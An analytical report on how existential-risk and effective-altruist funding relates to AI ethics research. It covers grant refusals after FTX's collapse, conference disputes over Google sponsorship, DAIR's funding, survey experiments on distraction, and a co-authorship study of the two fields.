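No AI ethics researcher or organisation appears to have publicly refused or returned a grant from an existential-risk funder, though some may have done so privately. The known public refusals came from other fields, and all involved the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. AI ethics groups have publicly rejected money from technology companies, especially Google, but only some of their reasons apply to existential-risk funders.

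Harsh criticism of these funders is common, but it doesn't show that the critics have refused grants. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, accused effective altruism of driving AI research in a harmful direction. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European group AlgorithmWatch, object that longtermists receive "outsized resources", but don't report that AlgorithmWatch turned any down.

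The lack of public refusals is some evidence that refusals are rare, since people in AI ethics announced their breaks with Google loudly. But researchers have had few chances to refuse, because these funders have made few offers to the field.

### FTX's money

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, was one of effective altruism's best-known donors. FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations before it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, according to New York Times figures in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Anthropic received $500 million of this. Many of the other recipients worked on AI safety, so ethics researchers probably had little to give back.

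Two organisations turned down FTX money before the company collapsed, according to Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, considered an offer and declined it. MITRE, an American research organisation, was offered $485,000 in May 2022 to study the security of biological weapons. It declined the gift and asked FTX's Future Fund to remove the grant from its website. Neither organisation would say why it declined.

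Others returned money afterwards. The Topos Institute, a mathematics institute, announced on 19 November in its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) that it had begun returning $30,000 received for a research retreat, because it believed FTX's actions were not in line with its values. On 20 December the investigative newsroom ProPublica (2022) cited the fraud allegations when it said it would return $1.6 million, the first part of a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation.

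The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, set its FTX grant aside and by 2024 had returned it to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative costs. In *Funding from FTX*, the group called the decision "particularly straightforward" because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. It thought returning the money was a harder moral question for groups that had already spent their grants and were less likely to raise more.

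Everyone who returned money after the collapse was reacting to alleged fraud. A malaria charity would have had the same reason to return it, so these cases provide little evidence about whether researchers object to longtermist priorities.

### Company money

The disputes over Google are much better documented. Google's ethical AI team lost Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell two months later. FAccT then suspended Google as a sponsor. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, said the executive committee had judged a pause to be "in the best interests of the community", according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*. The break was only partial, because DeepMind, another sponsor, was also a Google company, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*.

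On 10 May 2021, three groups that support under-represented researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), stopped accepting sponsorship from Google. They condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and a third employee, April Christina Curley, and said Google had set a dangerous precedent for what research it would permit. Their refusal was conditional, and they urged Google to allow research critical of its products and offered to meet its leaders. Inside Higher Ed reported that some academics wanted universities to go further and stop taking Google's money until it committed to externally enforced standards of research integrity.

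FAccT's steering committee voted on sponsors again for the 2022 conference and rejected Google and Meta. It accepted $75,000 each from DeepMind, Amazon and Sony AI. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) worried that the committee might be rejecting only companies that had recently been in the news, even if others were similar. Barocas worked for Microsoft, another sponsor, and acknowledged the conflict in the review. Companies provided 71 per cent of the year's $365,000 in sponsorship, and the rest came from three foundations, Luminate, Sloan and MacArthur. No existential-risk funder was a sponsor, but the committee had not rejected any.

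These groups had a specific grievance against Google, which had parted ways with researchers they knew and admired after a dispute over research on the kind of product it makes. A company also has a direct interest in what auditors find about its products. Existential-risk funders don't sell face-analysis or hiring software, although some have held stakes in AI companies, as Jaan Tallinn did in DeepMind and Dustin Moskovitz did in Anthropic.

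Some recipients refuse corporate money. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, takes money from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund but not from corporations or executives at top AI companies. The AI Now Institute has accepted no corporate donations since mid-2022. The Future of Life Institute says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it takes no money from AI companies and is not an effective altruist organisation. A researcher who wanted to boycott "effective altruist money" would have to decide whether to accept that denial.

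Existential-risk funders draw an objection that other funders don't, because they rank problems and rank present harms low. Amazon can sponsor a fairness conference without taking a view on whether discrimination matters less than extinction. Müller and Spielkamp argue that under longtermist arithmetic, no violation of anyone's rights today can matter as much as extinction. On their account, an ethics researcher who takes the money helps people whose method will always rank the researcher's own subject below extinction.

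### Do the reasons for refusing hold up?

Barocas and Hildebrandt list six risks of sponsorship and stress that these apply to every sponsor, not only companies. The three most relevant to existential-risk funders are that the donor will steer research, that the donor will gain undeserved legitimacy, and that researchers will lose the trust of the people they study.

Steering is the most serious of these. *From whistleblower laws to unions* (Berkman Klein Center, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Rediet Abebe on Google's money. She acknowledged that one person might keep funding separate from research, but said that if many researchers depend on the same source, "in aggregate there's going to be an influence". This can happen without any donor tampering with results. A laboratory that studied wrongful benefit decisions, for example, would have had to change its subject or its argument to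 qualify for Open Philanthropy's 2025 governance call.

The size of these funders makes the problem worse. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. One per cent of that would pay for twenty grants of $500,000, the size of Humanity AI's first awards. A programme that was small by Coefficient Giving's standards could quickly become one of the main private funders of AI ethics.

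Recipients can partly protect themselves from a funder's influence. General support, the usual form of a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant, lets the recipient choose its own research questions. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* puts all contributions into one pool and gives sponsors no say over papers or speakers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Our Contributions Policy* (2020) also gives donors no control over the institute's research. But a laboratory that wants its grant renewed may avoid subjects its funder dislikes. Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed capping each sponsor's share of FAccT's sponsorship money at 20 per cent. A similar limit would help a laboratory more than disclosure would, because the laboratory could afford to lose any one donor.

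How much legitimacy a grant gives the funder depends on who takes the money. A funder that gave a famous critic $100,000 could cite the grant as proof of its broad interests while spending a thousand times as much on AI safety. A grant to a little-known laboratory would do less for the funder's reputation. FAccT now states that accepting support does not imply endorsement of a donor's values or actions. Such a statement takes little effort to make and the public can easily miss it, but Barocas and Hildebrandt give a good reason for preferring it to detailed moral tests. If a conference sets strict criteria for its donors, any donor that meets them can present that as proof of good character.

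There is much less evidence on trust. Barocas and Hildebrandt warn that people may become less willing to take part in studies, or may stay away from a conference if its choice of sponsor makes them feel unwelcome. Black in AI had concrete grounds for this fear because Gebru was one of its founders. It is harder to say whether a claimant wrongly accused of fraud would recognise Coefficient Giving's name, or care that it had paid for an interview. Researchers could find out by naming the funder in half of their invitations and comparing acceptance rates.

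### What refusing costs

In 2022 FAccT's essential costs, such as the venue and streaming, came to $386,500, while registration fees brought in $187,000. Without outside money the conference would have been nearly $200,000 short, even before the $190,000 it spent on travel grants. Turning every sponsor away would have hurt students, campaigners and scholars from poorer countries most.

A conference that relies on foundations may also divert money from civil society groups that have no other source of funding. Barocas and Hildebrandt use this point to defend company sponsorship, and it applies at least as well to existential-risk money. If Tallinn funded a university laboratory, Ford and MacArthur could spend their money on a group that would never qualify for a grant from him.

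Other foundations also have technology money. Good Ventures' fortune comes from Facebook, now part of Meta, which FAccT rejected as a sponsor. But eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife set up Luminate, which FAccT accepted. Barocas and Hildebrandt add that foundations often invest their endowments in the companies a conference might want to avoid. Anyone who objects to existential-risk funders mainly because of the source of their wealth would also have to refuse several of the usual alternatives.

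Refusing money can still be worthwhile if it changes what the donor does. Google wanted to be seen at these events, so the three groups could deny it that visibility by refusing its money. But a funder that never planned to support AI ethics loses nothing when an ethics researcher refuses its money, and will probably spend it on another safety project.

### How Gebru's institute pays for its work

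Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021 with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, according to The Washington Post. Code for Science and Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S* says the nonprofit took on DAIR as a sponsored project. Code for Science and Society received the early grants on DAIR's behalf.

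DAIR's two largest known founding grants came with few conditions. Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records $1 million, and MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* records another $1 million for use "across all aspects of its operations". Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) adds nearly $200,000 for documenting AI's harms to marginalised groups and for more accessible research. If the $3.7 million total includes that grant, Kapor and Open Society together gave about $1.5 million. Ford and MacArthur later renewed their support, and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records its most recent renewal.

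| Funder | Approved or announced | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | October 2021 | $1,000,000 | Core support to March 2024 |
| MacArthur | 2021 | $1,000,000 | Flexible support for two years |
| Rockefeller | March 2022 | Nearly $200,000 | Research on harms to marginalised groups |
| MacArthur | 2023 | $450,000 | Flexible support for 11 months |
| Ford | August 2023 | $1,100,000 | Core support to September 2025 |
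| MacArthur | 2025 | $800,000 | General operating support for 22 months |

This kind of money suits research that companies and existential-risk funders are unlikely to commission. Raesetje Sefala, a fellow at DAIR, built a collection of satellite images to trace how racial segregation persists in South African neighbourhoods. Gebru told Communications of the ACM, in *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, that such work is very difficult to publish in computer science. Milagros Miceli, another fellow, studied people who label data for AI systems, including Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who had to follow instructions in English.

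Gebru said she did not know how long support from friendly foundations would last, and she didn't want DAIR to start "catering to a specific group of funders". She hoped to find more donors and earn some revenue. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) reports that DAIR planned eventually to sell ethics consulting. The foundations' sums are also modest beside those in AI safety. Ford and MacArthur's five grants total $4.35 million, about an eighth of one grant Redwood Research received from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

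DAIR's list of funders is not evidence that Gebru turned down existential-risk money. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) promised independence from large technology companies and did not mention effective altruism.

### What grant lists leave out

A list of grants doesn't show whether a funder rejected fairness laboratories, the laboratories refused to apply, or neither side contacted the other. Hostility probably keeps some people from applying. A researcher who agrees with Müller and Spielkamp has little reason to spend weeks on a proposal to Coefficient Giving, and a grantmaker who has read their paper may not bother to contact such researchers. To that extent, both sides have chosen the low level of funding.

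But many researchers, whatever they thought of longtermism, may have stayed away simply because the funder had made their subject ineligible. Coefficient Giving's staff also usually look for grantees themselves, so a shortage of applications explains less there than at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even at that fund, too few applications can't explain why the fairness evaluators fell short of their estimate in 2025.

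Several ethics researchers have worked with existential-risk funders. Emma Pierson and Angelina Wang's laboratory accepted grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had served on FAccT's steering committee, helped choose the fairness track's grants in 2025. Nobody knows how typical they are. A survey could ask researchers who publish at FAccT whether they would take such money and whether any of these funders had ever approached them. If most would take it, the funders' own rules would be the more likely cause of the gap. Even a generous new programme for fairness research might struggle to find applicants if most would refuse.

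## Did effective-altruist money split AI ethics from AI safety?

Effective-altruist money probably did not split a single field, because AI ethics and AI safety had different founders, methods and moral premises before large grants reached either. But the money let AI safety grow quickly without relying on the university departments and conferences where its researchers would have met people from AI ethics. Some of it also went to companies building the systems that critics worry about. It is much harder to tell whether the money took students, grants or political attention away from present-harms research. The best experiments measure public opinion, and nobody has tracked where the students and grants would otherwise have gone.

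### The charge

Timnit Gebru's essay in Wired appeared on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy and on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gebru wrote that effective altruism had gained "alarming levels of influence" and was driving the research agenda in AI. She argued that the result was a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. She was therefore accusing donors of helping to cause harm, which is a stronger charge than neglecting discrimination.

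Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the argument in a 2024 paper for the journal First Monday. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they wanted to explain how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI, and traced much of the motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. TESCREAL is Torres's acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these look forward to technology that would radically change or replace humankind. Torres wrote in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the same people were involved in several of the movements. Nick Bostrom, for example, helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

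Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive fully explains what oil companies do but only half or less of what AI companies do. Two of DeepMind's founders had long been involved in these movements before they started the company, and Google later bought it hoping to make money. On this account, the people who warn of an AI catastrophe and the people racing to build powerful AI come from the same movement. Torres belonged to it for ten years and worked on AI safety.

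These arguments combine several claims that need different evidence:

- Money created a separate field of AI safety.
- It drew people and attention away from present harms.
- It gave AI companies a language of safety that excused what they were building.
- It shaped government policy.

### Forums, forecasts and prizes

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), published in the same issue of First Monday, is the closest study of how AI safety sustains itself. It examines online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography, a study based on observing how a community works and talks.

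Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities reinforce one another. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the online forums. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety research posted on the same forums. Friends, career advice, reading and professional standards all come from one community, whose members then take its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

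The study also found that the community depends heavily on trust and reputation, and that such a close network risks everyone thinking alike. In principle, prizes can counter this. In 2022 FTX's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI, which rewarded disagreement, but only on a question the funder had chosen.

Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the Future Fund's money went to computer science professors as course buyouts, which let them do research instead of teaching for a semester. Some of the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and did not look into the aims behind it. She and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She thought more disclosure would show how some voices were crowding out others.

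The study is good evidence that AI safety built its own institutions with donors' help. It can't show that AI ethics lost anything as a result, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left that community out. The issue's authors also helped review one another's papers. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, said they wanted a supportive process because earlier reviewers had discouraged several authors from writing about power in computing. That motive is reasonable, but the process may have given sceptics less chance to challenge the argument before publication.

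### Did money create a separate field?

The order of events counts against the idea that money divided a single community.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky founds what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2011 | Oxford academics coin the name "effective altruism" |
| December 2014 | Researchers start FAT ML, a group on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning |
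| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds its Puerto Rico conference, and Elon Musk gives it $10 million |
| August 2016 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy |
| November 2017 | The AI Now Institute opens in New York |
| December 2020 | Gebru loses her job at Google |
| February 2022 | FTX launches its Future Fund |
| 30 November 2022 | Wired publishes Gebru's essay |
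| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause in training the most powerful AI |
| 31 March 2023 | The *Stochastic Parrots* authors reply |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on extinction risk |

According to the dates in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), the fairness group and the Puerto Rico conference came within weeks of each other. Neither broke away from the other. MIT Technology Review explains that effective altruism drew on early work at Yudkowsky's institute, so research on AI risk helped shape the movement before effective altruists became the main donors to that research.

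The fields also started from different ideas. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who worried about machines that did not yet exist, while the researchers behind FAT ML worked on systems that already made decisions about people. Friedrich (2023) observes in *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* that safety researchers talk about utility functions, agents and incentives, and ethics researchers about fairness and accountability. A person trained in one field would have trouble judging a paper from the other, even if the same funder supported both fields.

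The history Gebru and Torres give fits this explanation better than it fits the idea of a split. If AI safety grew out of transhumanism and related movements, as they argue, it was never part of AI ethics. The stronger version of their charge is that donors made one small tradition far larger and more powerful than it would otherwise have become.

There is good evidence for that version. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and safety researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem. Rejection gave them a reason to leave academia, and donors' money made it possible. Without that money, they might have had to persuade university departments and public funders, which would have meant sharing seminars and reviewers with people who studied fairness. The field might also have stayed tiny instead.

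The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition could help decide between these possibilities. A researcher could check whether applicants who narrowly won later wrote fewer papers with colleagues in AI ethics than applicants who narrowly lost. But outsiders would need the list of losing applicants to do this. Maps of co-authorship show how far apart the two fields are now, but they don't show what caused the separation.

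### Google and the 2023 letters

Some of the hostility came from disputes that did not involve effective-altruist donors. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a video meeting in November 2020, called at short notice, in which the executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw a paper on language models or take her name off it. The paper led to Gebru's departure. Ethics researchers who had watched this happen might understandably distrust any account of AI's dangers that technology executives readily endorsed.

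The disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was central to another quarrel in March 2023. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Stochastic Parrots* was the first work the letter cited for its claim that advanced AI posed profound risks to humanity. More than 33,000 people eventually signed the letter.

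The paper's four listed authors, Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply nine days after the letter's date. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated material, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They attributed the harms to what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking people's data without consent. They wanted rules to make those companies transparent and accountable. They also rejected longtermism, which they named as the ideology behind the letter.

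The second public statement, in May, was a single sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it. Many ethics researchers took this as confirmation that the companies preferred to talk about a future catastrophe. In June, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, also discusses a Washington Post article on how Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse".

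The influence of money is hard to separate from that of ideas. Donors such as Vitalik Buterin had funded the organisation behind the March letter, so their money helped produce its campaign. But the four authors would presumably have objected to the same letter if it had been unfunded. The worry that fear of future AI diverts resources also predates both letters and FTX's grants. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces it to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo.

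### Do warnings of catastrophe distract the public?

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini argued that dismissing existing harms as less important than hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". An essay in Noema that July suggested that one alarming subject can push out the rest, because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another.

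Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

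Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how serious they would be. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
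| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many tests a few would probably look significant by chance.

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without reliably making them less worried about present harms. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger third study, though that study had no British participants.

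Friedrich ran a much smaller survey of 82 people for a course on AI safety. Those who answered questions about AI safety first were no less concerned about bias and no less supportive of funding research on it. They were somewhat more supportive of policies against bias. People who worried about one subject also tended to worry about the other, although the correlation was weak (0.28). Because the sample was so small, the survey adds only a little to Hoes and Gilardi's result.

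These experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which a frightening headline makes a reader stop caring about bias. But they don't show where grants or students went. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a foundation with $10 million has to divide it and a student can write only one thesis. Also, a small number of grantmakers, professors, editors and officials make the decisions that matter, and they may react differently from the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open the question of institutions' priorities and funding.

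### Did present-harms research lose money and people?

Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked at what happened after the letters of spring 2023. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, closer to the safety side, calls each piece of evidence weak on its own.

Prominent critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before, and Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose. But ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate that from the effect of interest in existential risk. Only four of the 14 topics, people and organisations tested showed an effect distinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Bender and for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, and with fewer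 for "copyright" and "AI ethics". The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald accepts is unrealistic.

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. Ford also renewed DAIR's grant that month. Grunewald warned that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so any loss might not have appeared yet. Ford and MacArthur are also the foundations one would least expect to lose interest in discrimination. A better test would follow donors with no settled view, such as newly rich technology executives choosing their first cause.

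Attention to ethics could also have grown and still be lower than it would have been without the letters. Suppose AI's effects on society receive 100 units of attention, with 20 going to safety and 80 to ethics. If the total doubles and the two split it evenly, ethics gets 100 units, but its share falls from 80 to 50 per cent. If ChatGPT alone would have raised the total to 180 with no change in shares, ethics would have had 144. A defender can compare 100 with 80 and find a gain, while a critic can compare 100 with 144 and find a large loss. We can't tell from Grunewald's figures which comparison is right, because nobody observed a 2023 with ChatGPT but without the letters.

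The same problem affects the critics' figures. AlgorithmWatch cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety as part of an argument that preparing for superintelligence has come to seem more urgent than corporate accountability. But Open Philanthropy might otherwise have given that money to pandemic preparedness or farm animal welfare. To show that present-harms research lost out, a critic would need evidence that a donor seriously considered funding it and then chose safety instead.

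There is better reason to suspect that AI safety attracted students who might have gone into AI ethics. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold, according to Transformer. Ahmed told Hendrix that she often met people wearing effective-altruist merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. A welcoming group and a paid place may have mattered more to such students than a settled view about extinction. But some might otherwise have gone into finance or built AI products. Researchers could survey MATS applicants about what else they had applied for. Unsuccessful applicants would be especially informative because they had to do something else.

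### A language of safety for AI companies

The strongest evidence that effective-altruist money helped companies build AI comes from the companies' finances. FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was much smaller than the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders and backers had promised in 2015. Torres also says Yudkowsky played an important part in getting DeepMind founded and funded, and notes that Sam Altman has said Yudkowsky inspired him and many others to work on artificial general intelligence.

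Some people in AI safety accept this part of the charge. Jonathan Salter founded PauseAI Sweden and has directed Effective Altruism Stockholm since 2019. He has argued that many of the AI safety movement's actions sped up what it wanted to prevent, according to Chalmers' *A history of how the AI safety movement shot itself in the foot*.

It is harder to show that talk of safety excused building AI. A critic would need internal documents, or a case in which regulators left a company alone because it sounded responsible. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of general intelligence often serves commercial interests. It cites OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which defined general intelligence as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. The agreement shows that lofty language can be tied to commercial goals, but it concerns the promise of AI more than its dangers.

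Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues question whether fear of extinction increased investment in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. They also point out that academics and civil society figures signed the May statement alongside the executives. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper's argument is convincing for 2023, but it doesn't address the earlier claim that safety-minded people and money helped start the companies.

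Companies have also emphasized present harms. Nick Clegg of Meta and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, both said in 2023 that speculation about distant risks was crowding out more immediate problems. If executives can resist new rules by talking about either extinction or present harms, which one they talk about probably matters less than critics think. Warning of extinction may even lead to stricter regulation than a company wants.

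### Did the money shape policy?

Metcalf told Hendrix, without giving a source, that effective-altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and asked how much "oxygen" this took up. Hendrix added that Senator Chuck Schumer had asked people around the room at one of his AI forums to estimate the probability of doom, although the guests apparently included Janet Haven of Data & Society, which studies AI's social effects.

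The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is the clearest case of catastrophic risk dominating an agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, according to Grunewald, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. This division of labour makes sense only if those processes work, and in 2025 Britain's AI institute announced that it would not focus on bias.

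American policy in the same period, by contrast, addressed present harms, which would be surprising if donors had pushed them off the agenda. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Bills introduced in Congress that year dealt with deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

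Showing that fellowships mattered would require evidence from the congressional offices themselves. A researcher could compare an office's bills and hearing questions before and after a fellow arrived, and with those of offices that had no fellow. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that donors bought access for people worried about catastrophe. It is much less clear that this access blocked any laws that present-harms researchers wanted.

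### Is the conflict a misunderstanding?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has worked mainly on AI safety, argues that the perceived conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings. He thinks they should unite against "accelerationists", who fear regulation more than they fear AI. He questions the assumption that the fields compete for a fixed supply of attention, because interest in one may spill over to the other. He also found far more calls for safety researchers to keep quiet than for ethics researchers to do so.

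Häggström blames his own side, the safety researchers, for part of the confusion. They often defended their work with longtermist arguments, which made the danger sound remote even though many of them now expect it within years. He still accepts those arguments but thinks it would be clearer to tell people that they and their families are at risk. He also says that ethics researchers rarely give good reasons for dismissing that risk. He suggests that some mock it as science fiction out of habit, and that others struggle to fit a threat to everyone equally into a worldview centred on privileged and marginalised groups.

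Critics could answer that safety researchers complain less because they have far more private funding, and so have little need to ask ethics researchers to step aside. They could also object to his use of psychology, since one could just as easily speculate that safety researchers believe in extinction risk because donors pay them to study it.

They would mainly reply that they understand AI safety well and disagree with it. Burrell wants developers to build AI for specific jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can understand and control a system with a limited purpose. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains Gebru and Torres's argument that a system with undefined uses cannot be built safely. Many safety researchers want general AI once they know how to control it, so Torres expects them to side with the accelerationists as soon as they think they have solved alignment.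 Häggström admits that this view has some support, since the heads of the leading companies endorse safety and race ahead anyway. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of deception for quoting Geoffrey Hinton's remark that superhuman AI is a more serious threat than discrimination and cutting the end of the sentence, where Hinton said that people must urgently confront discrimination too.

The two sides can also want incompatible policies. A reader of Friedrich's post pointed out that some people worried about catastrophe have favoured only a few AI developers, to reduce the pressure to race, whereas people worried about present harms fear that concentration of power. A government that took extinction seriously might also restrict civil liberties in ways that would be indefensible if the risk were small. Friedrich replied that competition law and taxes could deal with concentrated power, and that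 the disagreement was about facts, not moral principles. Even if it is about facts, more civility will not settle it, because the two groups would still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whom to trust with the power to prevent one.

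## How far apart are the two fields when measured?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety write together less often than they would if they chose co-authors without regard to field, and very few of their papers discuss the other field at any length. But the separation is less unusual than the headline figures suggest. In the larger of two recent studies, half of the authors with at least two papers had work that touched both fields, and much of the pattern that the study describes as a fragile bridge between them also appears in scrambled data. Neither study recorded who paid for the research, so neither can test whether effective-altruist money caused the gap.

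### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University ran the larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, released in December 2025. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the main conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept any paper that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". That left 11,831. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.

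In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had sorted by hand, the keywords caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but they also let in about half of the papers that did not belong, so the second filter was necessary. The language model did much better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. Roytburg and Miller report the two people's agreement with each other as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but 0.925 is 111 divided by 120, the uncorrected share of cases on which they agreed.

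The researchers then labelled each paper by its keywords. Papers with only safety keywords were "pure safety" (2,874), those with only ethics keywords were "pure ethics" (2,959), and the other 609 were "mixed". They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. They dropped authors with a single paper, because including so many of them would have made the co-authorship network too sparse to analyse. The network linked any two of the remaining 4,564 authors who had written a paper together.

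Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller put it at 83.1 per cent. If the two groups were about the same size and authors paired up at random, it would be about 50 per cent.

### What happened to the mixed authors?

Of the 4,564 authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328, or 51.0 per cent, were mixed. The 83.1 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on how Roytburg and Miller treated the mixed authors, which they do not explain.

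Their other figures give a clue. Homophily was 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors, so the overall figure is higher than both. This can happen because a link between the fields counts against both groups' figures but only once in the total. If 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links stay within safety, there are 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.774 links inside safety for every link between the fields. The same sum for ethics gives 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.145. The overall share is then:

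(2.774 + 2.145) ÷ (2.774 + 2.145 + 1) = 83.1 per cent

This matches the published number exactly, and the same method reproduces the table's other nine overall figures to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Because the method allows for only two groups, Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

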